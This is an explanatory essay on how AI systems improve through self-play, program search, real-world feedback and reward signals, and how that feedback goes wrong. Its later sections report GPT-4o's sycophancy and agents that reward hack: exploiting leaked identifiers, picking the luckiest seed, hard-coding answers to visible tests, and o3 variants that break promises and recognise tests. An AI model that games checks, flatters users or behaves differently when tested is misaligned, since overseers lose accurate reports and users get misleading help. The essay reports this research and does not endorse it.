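In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave both roles to one language model and used Python as the verifier. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the output. This yields three kinds of exercise: predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples, half of them hidden from the model. Python checks the answers by running code again.

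A proposed program enters the training set only if it runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output when run twice. As in the later work on Lean, the reward for setting a problem is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts in which the model solves it, but the reward is zero if the model always or never solves it. The reward is therefore 0.875 for a problem the model solves once in eight attempts and 0.125 for one it solves seven times in eight.

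The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, the average score of a programming model with 7 billion weights rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, which it had not practised during this training. Larger models gained more. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage, since the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. Some of the gain in mathematics may therefore come from sharpening abilities it already had.

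Checking the problems matters as much as checking the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in a similar way to predict what programs print. The model started at about 14% accuracy. They rewarded it either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its own other answers, and ran each version with and without the filter on new problems.

| Reward for an answer | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without it |
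|---|---|---|
| Matches Python's output | 71% | 0.2% |
| Agrees with the model's other answers | 67% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, the training set filled up with programs that have no single right output, for example because their output depends on a random ordering. The model could then learn little from any reward. Rewarding agreement also failed in the same way as majority voting, as the model gave identical answers. In a simpler language where every program has exactly one output, training on correct answers did not collapse even without the filter, but training on agreement still did.

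Letting through some faulty programs was enough to cause failure. Accuracy on the practised task was still 65% when the filter let through 20% of them, but 0.4% when it let through 40%. A filter that accepts every valid program and 40% of faulty ones has a J of 0.6, far above the zero at which *Rate or Fate?* predicts that training turns harmful. That prediction assumes a fixed set of problems, whereas in self-play faulty problems influence which problems the model writes next, so errors compound.

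With a perfect filter, the model also stagnated. It learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old problems until about step 440. By the end, fewer than 1% of its new problems were usable. Pu and colleagues found that this shortage came mainly from a lack of problems at the right difficulty, and suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

Later systems have kept improving for more rounds. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge along with the problem-setter and the solver, and was still improving in its tenth round. By then it had gained 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 on tasks without them. Two earlier systems, R-Zero and G-Zero, peaked in the second round. *G-Zero* (2026) reports that in an exploratory third round, the model's answers became so short that a quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidates for training. The paper attributes this partly to reward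 hacking. Ten rounds is still a short run, but J-Zero's results suggest that at least some of the early plateaus came from the methods and not from a limit on self-play.

Specialised checkers can also make small models competitive with much larger ones. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights practised optimisation problems using feedback from a mathematical solver. It outperformed a general-purpose model with 744 billion weights on optimisation benchmarks.

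### Searching for better programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs without changing the language model that writes them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to alter some of the better ones, scores the results with an evaluator, and adds them to the population. If the task is to pack circles into a square, for instance, the evaluator can check that no circles overlap and measure how large they are. Researchers have since used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solutions to certain problems, including finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

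The approach does not depend on one company's system. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source counterpart, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

AlphaEvolve has also improved the training of the Gemini models that write its programs. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up one important operation in that training by 23%, which shortened training as a whole by 1%. This is recursive self-improvement, but on a small scale. If every generation of models shortened the next training run by another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 generations.

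AlphaEvolve also needs a user to set its problems, normally by supplying the goal, a starting program and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, found that experts spent months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Many of the requirements became clear only once they saw early results. The search was automatic, but building a self-improvement signal that matched the target took a lot of human work.

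### What tests leave out

A test suite covers only the behaviour that someone thought to test, whereas a proof checker covers every step of a proof. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much this limit of test suites matters on SWE-bench Verified, the source of SICA's bug reports. Four maintainers, who decide which changes their open-source projects accept, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each change.

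The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR measured the AI results against that figure. For example, if maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, METR counted this as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

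METR does not present this as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after a review, and METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the complaints. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. METR found weak evidence that approval by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but the evidence largely disappeared when METR included only the leading model at each date.

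Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm a particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected one for only one of 27 issues.

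When a system improves itself by passing tests, tests that are too strict hide some real gains, while tests that are too loose give the system no reason to write code that other people can read and maintain. Developers can add style checks or a model that reviews the code, but the model brings back the weaknesses of a learned judge.

### Where new problems come from

AI systems can improve at games, formal mathematics and short programs without getting problems from slow interaction with the real world. AlphaZero needed no problems from outside, and the Lean solver got further with invented problems than without them. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of them, and that slow interaction with the real world is the only source, which is too strong for these domains. Reed accepts that code is unusual, because a program's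 text is the work itself, while text about most other jobs only describes the work.

But outside games, self-improvement loops without outside guidance ran out of useful problems or drifted away from them. In the Lean experiments, a problem-setter that never saw the unsolved target problems produced plenty of difficult theorems, yet the solver did no better on the targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Existing text can also be a source of new problems. According to *SPADE* (2026), a system called PasoDoble bases its problems on a store of knowledge and kept improving beyond the point where R-Zero stopped. This postpones the shortage for as long as the system can find new problems in the text.

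Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need a guide that also learns. It could train on the solver's history, giving high scores to practice problems that soon led to a solution of the target. This would automate the choice of practice problems, but not the choice of targets. Chen and colleagues argue that better verifiers will not settle that choice either, because someone first has to decide what is worth evaluating.

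## What does acting in the world provide that stored data cannot?

In chess, formal mathematics and short programs, a computer can work out what would follow from any move it considers. It can't work out in the same way whether a new drug will cure patients, how a shirt will slide under a robot's gripper, or whether a programmer will keep a suggested edit. Someone has to try it and look at the result. Stored data contain the results of many earlier attempts, but those attempts reflect the questions and mistakes of the people who made them. A system that acts can choose what to observe next, change one thing and see what happens, and see the results of its own mistakes.

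### Choosing the question

Suppose a material fails above a certain temperature, which could lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. Each test heats one sample and shows whether it fails. A system that chooses its own tests can try 0.5 first, then 0.75 if the sample survived or 0.25 if it failed, and so on. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it to less than a thousandth of the scale.

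A stored table of tests at random temperatures is much less informative, because most of the tests lie far from the failure point. After n random tests, the gap between the hottest sample that survived and the coolest that failed averages about 2/n of the temperature range. Narrowing the gap to a thousandth of the range therefore takes about 2,000 random tests. Halving that gap takes one more test at a chosen temperature, or about 2,000 more at random ones.

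How many questions a system saves by choosing them well depends on how much each answer can rule out. If one of 1,000 compounds cures a disease and each test tries a single compound, a system that can't tell which are promising needs about 500 tests on average, whatever order it tries them in. In the digit experiment by Zenil and colleagues, chosen positions did only somewhat better than random ones.

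A system that gets better at choosing tests learns more from each one, and what it learns may help it choose the next. Real-world feedback could therefore compound even if every test took as long as before. But a yes-or-no test supplies at most one bit of information, so even the most intelligent system needs about ten such tests to single out one of 1,000 equally likely temperatures. Once a system chooses its tests perfectly, it can learn faster only if the tests become quicker, more numerous or more detailed.

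### Intervening

Some questions remain open however many records a system has, because the records show what happened but not why. Suppose a hospital treats 2,000 patients, and its doctors give a new drug mostly to the sickest.

| | Survived with the drug | Survived without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 180 of 200 (90%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 400 of 800 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
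| All cases | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |

The drug raises survival by ten percentage points in both groups, but in the hospital as a whole it seems to lower survival by 14 points. If the records include how ill each patient was, an analyst can compare patients who were equally ill. If they don't, the analyst sees only the bottom row. That row would look the same if the drug really lowered survival by 14 points and all the patients had been equally ill. More records of the same kind would make the two percentages more precise without showing which explanation is right.

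A randomised trial settles whether the drug helps by assigning it with coin flips. The two groups then have about the same number of severe cases, and survival is about 70% with the drug and 60% without it. Apart from chance variation, the coin flips also balance differences that nobody recorded.

Analysts can estimate a drug's effects from ordinary records if they assume, for example, that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. The records alone cannot confirm this assumption. Stored data may also include the results of earlier trials, so a model trained on the medical literature has learned a great deal from other people's interventions. But the literature has no trial results for treatments that have never been tested.

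The same reasoning applies to changes in an AI system. If users become happier after a company releases a new version, the new version may be better, or the company may have attracted users with easier tasks. Companies distinguish between these explanations with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Recordings of a good driver rarely show the car off course, so a system trained on them has little guidance once it drifts. One error leads to an unfamiliar situation, where another error is more likely, a problem researchers call compounding error.

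Suppose a system errs on 0.1% of steps while it stays on the expert's course, but gets every later step wrong after its first mistake. Over 100 steps, it would make about five mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier result that the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate on the expert's course. A task twice as long can therefore bring four times as many mistakes.

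Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then attempts the task. The expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached. The learner then trains on these answers together with all the earlier data, and the process repeats. The extra loss from the learner's mistakes then grows only in proportion to uTε, where u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches. If the expert can't recover from a mistake, as when a car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

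Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger and one lap of new data per round, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from a distance and never showed how to get free.

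Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that part of the problem came from how older methods scored errors. They used log loss, which penalises a learner according to how little probability it gave to the expert's actual action. The performance lost to mistakes then grows at most in proportion to T, as with DAgger, provided the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. Under those conditions, no interactive method can do better in general with the same number of complete demonstrations.

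An interactive method can also ask an expert about individual situations instead of complete demonstrations. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count each situation the expert labels, and prove that asking about situations the learner itself reaches takes fewer labels than plain imitation when mistakes are easy to recover from. On several simulated movement tasks, their method matched or beat plain imitation with half as many labels. The experts in these tests were programs, though, and a person's answer on request may cost more than a step in an existing recording, which can cancel the saving.

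For robots, the original worry may have been too mild. A learner can copy a chess move exactly but can only approximate a continuous action such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a simple imitator's error can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a physical system that naturally damps disturbances. In the paper's simulations, the error grew much less when the imitator committed to several actions at a time. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can also prevent the problem. But for some unstable systems, no method that relies only on recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential growth. The case for learning from one's own mistakes is therefore strongest in long physical tasks.

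*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) explains that DAgger's constant switching between the learner's actions and the expert's makes a system oscillate, so the expert struggles to give useful corrections. One variant therefore lets the expert decide when to take over. Another, ThriftyDAgger, has the robot request help when several versions of its controller disagree about what to do or when it estimates that it is likely to fail, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field. The robot then learns from its mistakes and also chooses which situations to ask about.

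### Rewards that come from results

DAgger treats the expert's action as correct, so a perfect learner would only match the expert. To do better, a system needs to know how its actions turned out. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI systems will learn mainly from the results of their actions, and that this data will eventually far exceed the human data they use today. David Silver worked on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

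Silver and Sutton start by distinguishing two kinds of reward. If an expert reads a cake recipe and predicts that the cake will taste good, the reward rests on human prejudgement. If someone eats the cake and reports how it tastes, the reward is grounded, meaning that it measures a consequence of the action. A system that learns from prejudgements can't discover good ideas that the experts underrate. Silver and Sutton call this limit an "impenetrable ceiling". Grounded rewards could come from exam results, heart rates, profits or carbon dioxide levels.

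Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have approached a physics problem in Newton's terms, and one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago in religious terms. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton expect AI systems will have to do the same.

No single measurement captures everything a user wants, so one proposal is to have a second network choose and combine measurements to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If the user is dissatisfied with the results, the network would use that feedback to adjust the combination. A little human judgement could then guide a lot of learning, although measurements taken from the world can still be poor proxies for what the user wants.

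The argument about prejudgement is most convincing where experts predict consequences poorly. It is less convincing where they can check an answer more easily than they can produce one, because their judgement can then take a system well beyond their own ability. The evidence for the wider forecast is weaker. Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This was offline computation with a verifier that is fast and almost never wrong, so it does not show that learning from slow and noisy measurements will work as well.

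### Three working systems

Several systems now learn from the results of their own actions outside a closed domain. They differ greatly in what they change and how long a cycle takes.

| System | Action | Observation | Update | One cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's coding assistant | Edits users' code | How users respond | The model's weights | About five hours |
| Physical Intelligence's robots | Fold clothes, assemble boxes | Camera images and a person's verdict on each attempt | The robot model's weights | 300 attempts for clothes, 960 for boxes |
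| OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks's laboratory | Mixes ingredients that make a protein | How much protein each mixture makes | The data GPT-5 uses to design new mixtures | About a month |

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has its own model for editing code, called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the cycle Cursor uses to train it. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns their responses into rewards, and updates the weights. It then runs the new version on its benchmarks to check whether it has become worse in other ways, and releases it if the results are good. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

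The short cycle serves the same purpose as DAgger's rounds. Users respond to what the current model does, so the data show its mistakes rather than those of a much older version. But the signal is so noisy that each update needs a great many interactions, which favours companies with many users. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many cycles produced the gains, so the figures don't show how quickly improvements add up. The model also found ways to earn rewards without helping users.

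The robots in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) learn from far fewer attempts. Their model had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. In each round, the robots attempt a task and people label each attempt a success or failure. A second network learns to predict how long the robot still needs to finish. If an action improves this forecast by enough, the program marks it as good. The robot model trains on both good and bad actions, along with their marks, and is told to produce good ones when the robot is at work.

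Two rounds of this raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%, without any human corrections. If every attempt took the full 200 seconds allowed, four robots could make a round's 300 attempts in just over four hours, not counting resets and retraining. In box assembly, people stepped in to correct mistakes during 360 of the 960 attempts in each round. Output fell after the first round but was double its original level after the second. Amin and colleagues found that corrections helped with large mistakes but did little for finer points such as speed, which the robots improved through their own attempts.

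Each round retrained the original model on all the data collected so far, because continuing from the latest version risked gradual drift. The next round therefore benefits from the better data an improved robot collects, but doesn't reuse its weights. Two rounds are too few to show whether the gains would compound. People still had to label the attempts and reset the scene after each one.

Laboratory experiments are slower because chemical reactions take time. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 designed mixtures of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients that make a fluorescent protein without living cells. Robots prepared about 29,500 different mixtures, generally let them react for 20 hours, and measured how brightly they glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results and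 designed the next round. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the published record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

Some of this progress came from people. Early measurements of the same mixture often varied by more than 40%, so staff changed the ingredient stocks until the typical variation was 17%. Before the fourth round, they improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Performance then jumped, but because so much changed at once, nobody can tell how much GPT-5 gained from its own earlier experiments. Although the laboratory ran tens of thousands of controlled tests on mixtures, it didn't run any on the improvement cycle itself. A second laboratory run without the new tools and paper could have separated these causes.

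GPT-5's stored knowledge also helped. Before seeing the record-holding recipe, the model suggested several of the ingredients that had made that recipe cheap. It still needed the experiments to find out which combinations worked and in what amounts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists further limits, including that the result covers only one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues used one of the best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, they could detect nine of them.

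### Simulation as a middle case

A simulator lets a system choose questions, intervene and make its own mistakes with little expense or risk. But the simulator's answers follow from what its designers built into it. If a robot simulator treats cloth as stiffer than it is, the robot will learn to fold stiff cloth, and more practice in the simulator won't correct the error. Developers can vary a property they are unsure of so that the robot learns to cope with a range of values, but this helps only if the true value lies within that range.

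Jackson and colleagues say reinforcement learning has worked so well for coding partly because software is unusually easy to simulate. They add that the person using the computer is much harder to simulate than the computer. Even a simulated computer has to be convincing. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that a model can sometimes tell when it is running in a fake environment.

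Cursor has one of the fastest real-world feedback loops, but it still trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, probably because simulated practice is cheap and its results are easier to score. It uses live responses to correct for what the simulations leave out. *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes that model's improvement to larger-scale training, more complex environments and new learning methods.

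Outside software, the gap between simulation and reality has been harder to close. Silver and Sutton point out that earlier systems mastered many simulated games and tasks with precisely defined rewards but did not move on to open-ended problems in the real world. They still include measurements from a materials simulator as an example of grounded rewards, though such measurements are only as accurate as the simulator's model of real materials.

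Developers therefore have to measure how much of a gain in simulation carries over to reality. If practice raises a robot's success rate from 60% to 90% in the simulator but only from 60% to 70% on real objects, a third of the gain has transferred. The simulator's ranking of different versions also matters, because a simulator that scores every version too high can still guide improvement if the versions it ranks highest are also the best in reality.

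Small physical experiments raise the same problem. Ginkgo's robots tested mixtures in plates with hundreds of tiny wells, but the record came from separate tests in 2-millilitre tubes, where the mixtures probably get more oxygen. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes and 0.29 in plates. Of the six best recipes Smith and colleagues list, the two that made the least protein in plates were among the top three in tubes. The tube results were too close to rank the recipes firmly, but a laboratory that used only plates could easily have discarded the cheapest one.

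## How does feedback go wrong, even when it comes from the world?

Feedback from the world can mislead when it measures something that only resembles the target, as Ginkgo's plates did. It can also measure the right thing but be weak because results arrive late, cost a lot, vary by chance or have several possible causes. Weak feedback mostly slows improvement, and better-designed trials can help. A misleading measure is more dangerous because a system may move further from the target as it gets better at raising that measure.

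### Waiting for results

Suppose a company takes one month to design a change and six months to find out whether it worked, and each design depends on the last result. The company completes about 1.7 cycles a year. If AI cut the design time to nothing, it would still complete only two. If each cycle brings a 10% gain, two cycles a year would raise ability by 21%, and ability would take four years to double.

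Parallel trials can recover some of the lost time. Finding a material's failure temperature to within a thousandth of the scale took ten tests in a row, or five years if each test lasts six months. If the company heats 31 samples at once, at evenly spaced temperatures, it narrows the range to 1/32 in one round and to 1/1,024 in two, using 62 samples over one year. With 1,023 samples, a single round would be enough.

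The company can do this because it knows in advance which temperatures might matter. It can't plan a trial to explain a side effect that nobody has seen yet. Trying more variants at once also brings diminishing returns. If the effects of the variants follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 beats the average by only about twice as much as the best of ten does.

Early indicators can save more time, but at greater risk. Suppose a measurement taken after one week has a correlation of 0.5 with the result after six months. Choosing changes by this indicator brings about half as much gain per cycle, but 26 cycles fit into the six months instead of one, so progress is about 13 times as fast. This assumes that the correlation holds while the system works to raise the indicator. The company can keep checking the indicator against six-month results, but by the time the first of these is available, the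 system has already made 26 changes based on the indicator.

### Noisy, unclear, outdated and dangerous results

Noise costs more to overcome in the world than on a benchmark. Telling a 52% success rate from 50% takes 9,800 trials of each version, which would cost almost $2 million for the two versions at $100 per trial.

Even an accurate result may not reveal its cause. An error message shows where a program stopped, which may be far from the mistake that stopped it. Tayal and colleagues describe this as the main remaining weakness of feedback from tools, since a model can receive a correct report and still misidentify the part of its work that caused the failure. Changes released together are even harder to judge. Ten changes that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible combinations, and testing each change alone will miss any harm that appears only when two are combined.

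Other people's reactions can also make a lesson out of date. A price that attracts customers this month may stop working once competitors match it. If a lesson loses half its value every three months and takes six months to learn, it has lost three-quarters of its value by the time the agent learns it. Tayal and colleagues point out that a long memory can make this worse, because the agent keeps applying lessons from conditions that no longer exist.

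Some trials are too dangerous to repeat. Developers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. That is practical for a robot that might drop a cup, but not for one that might release a pathogen. When failure is that dangerous, developers have to learn from simulations, near misses and smaller experiments, which are all proxies for the event they want to avoid.

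### Why the highest score misleads

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Part of the reason is the winner's curse, since picking the highest score also favours large errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for its size. If a score is true quality plus an independent error, both follow bell curves and the error averages zero, then

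expected quality = average + (score − average) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

where V_q and V_e are the variances of quality and error. Suppose both have a standard deviation of ten points. The best of 1,000 candidates will score about 46 points above average, but only 23 of those points are real.

Under these assumptions, a higher score still means higher expected quality, so the developer is disappointed but not harmed. The outcome changes if a few candidates' scores have enormous errors. Suppose every score is exact, except that one candidate in 1,000 happens to exploit a fault in the scorer and gets the top mark despite being of average quality.

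| Candidates tried | Chance that a faulty score wins | Average quality of the winner, in points above average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 15 |
| 100 | 10% | 23 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 12 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0 |

A developer who tested the scorer on 100 random candidates would probably miss its fault, but the search finds it, and a more powerful search does so more reliably.

Errors can also be systematic. Longer answers are often better, so a learned judge may come to reward length, but this rule fails for extremely long answers, where extra length no longer helps. Length may also correlate with quality only because well-informed writers have more to say, in which case padding an answer doesn't improve it. And a capable system may work out what the judge rewards and manipulate the judge. Researchers call these the extremal, causal and adversarial forms of Goodhart's law, and call the selection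 of random errors the regressional form.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a large reward model, a network that scores answers, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, to serve as proxies for it. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the large model's scores.

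They measured the amount of optimisation by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how much the model's answers have changed from those of the original model. Two formulas fitted the true score R:

Picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how useful the proxy is at the start, and β how quickly it stops being useful. In both formulas the true score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. In the first formula the peak comes at d = α/2β. Half that distance gives three-quarters of the maximum gain, and twice that distance returns the true score to its starting value. Gao and colleagues derived the first formula from data with n up to 1,000, then used it to predict results correctly for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models lowered β, and more training data generally improved the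 true score.

They attributed the decline mainly to extremal errors. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate a judge, which their own models were too weak to do.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

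The original curves left open how the limit depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an answer and tested it with proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is d², the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(K, log M)

Past a certain point, then, more optimisation is wasted unless feedback grows too, and even large increases in feedback add little. In its simplest form, the law implies that 500 times as many comparisons raise the best achievable gain by about 40%. If feedback grew exponentially, the gain would grow only with the square root of time. The trend held when random noise reversed a third of the comparisons.

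This severely limits improvement against a learned judge, but the result covers only a narrow setting. Aouad and colleagues fixed the comparisons in advance, used a model in place of people, and selected or reweighted stored answers without training a new model. A system might do better if it asked for comparisons where it is most uncertain, or if it collected new comparisons on each improved version's answers.

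### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and soon withdrew it because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released it despite several layers of checks.

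OpenAI trains such updates with a mixture of reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how memory and newer data were used. A thumbs-down is often informative because it usually means something went wrong. But users can prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

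A small change in how much each signal counts toward the reward can change which answers training favors. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer earns more reward as long as approval counts for less than a third of the total. Above a third, the flattering answer earns more, and every round of training makes flattery more likely.

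OpenAI's checks missed the sycophancy for different reasons. The model did well on benchmarks, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the quantitative results and released it.

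The A/B test was probably right about what it measured. Random assignment can show that a new version causes more approval, but not that approval is the right target. OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses, so the test shared an error with the new reward signal. Immediate approval failed as an early indicator, too. The statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

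OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday wider use had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to testers' impressions, and try early versions with volunteers.

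OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from the effects of the other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so the attempt to attribute effects to individual changes failed, as did the proxy.

### Reward hacking in current models

GPT-4o probably drifted towards flattery without planning to deceive its graders. Newer agents often look for shortcuts, and sometimes recognise them as such. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested this on machine-learning research, which an AI system would have to do to improve itself. Seven agents received data and tried to build the most accurate predictor they could. In one task, each record carried an identifier, and looking up other records with the same identifier revealed much of the answer. The lookup raised scores on the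 public test but was useless on a hidden test with new identifiers.

On average, two AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, at 76.1%. In half the runs, the instructions were only to get a high score, but an explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the average rate by just 6.2 percentage points. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment did not help. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs that both judges marked as hacking.

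*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that whether agents hack depends largely on the task, while the model determines how they do it. No agent hacked on competition mathematics problems. On more open tasks, some agents looked up which test questions their model had failed and wrote training examples to cover them. Agents based on GPT models seldom hacked, but when they did, they mostly repeated one training recipe with different random seeds and kept the best score, deliberately exploiting the winner's curse. An improvement cycle that accepted that score would count luck as progress.

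The source of the habit is less certain. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models hard programming problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to look up the answer instead of working it out. Gui argues that models learn this during reinforcement learning in environments that do leak answers. If so, a faulty signal in one round of training creates a tendency that persists after the fault is gone.

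Developers can reduce the problem. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a comparison published in December 2026 by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, in which GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates were all made by OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in how the company grades answers during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, that model was flagged for serious misbehaviour of any kind about half as often as its predecessor.

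However, a low rate on a test may not mean the model has learned the target. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's older o3 model from before any safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise and completing a task. When the copies were made from a version late in training, the first broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. When they were made from an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

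The later model had therefore become more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted. Such a model behaves like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty, so ordinary test scores don't distinguish the two. Højmark and colleagues also give examples of models that recognised a test of this tendency and chose the answer they expected it to reward. These experiments don't show that released models, which have had safety training, behave the same way. But they do mean that a fall in measured cheating could be partly due to models getting better at recognising tests.

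### Remedies and their costs

Hidden tests are the most direct way to expose a false gain. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large projects, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but the hidden scores were often far lower. The larger gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in project size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

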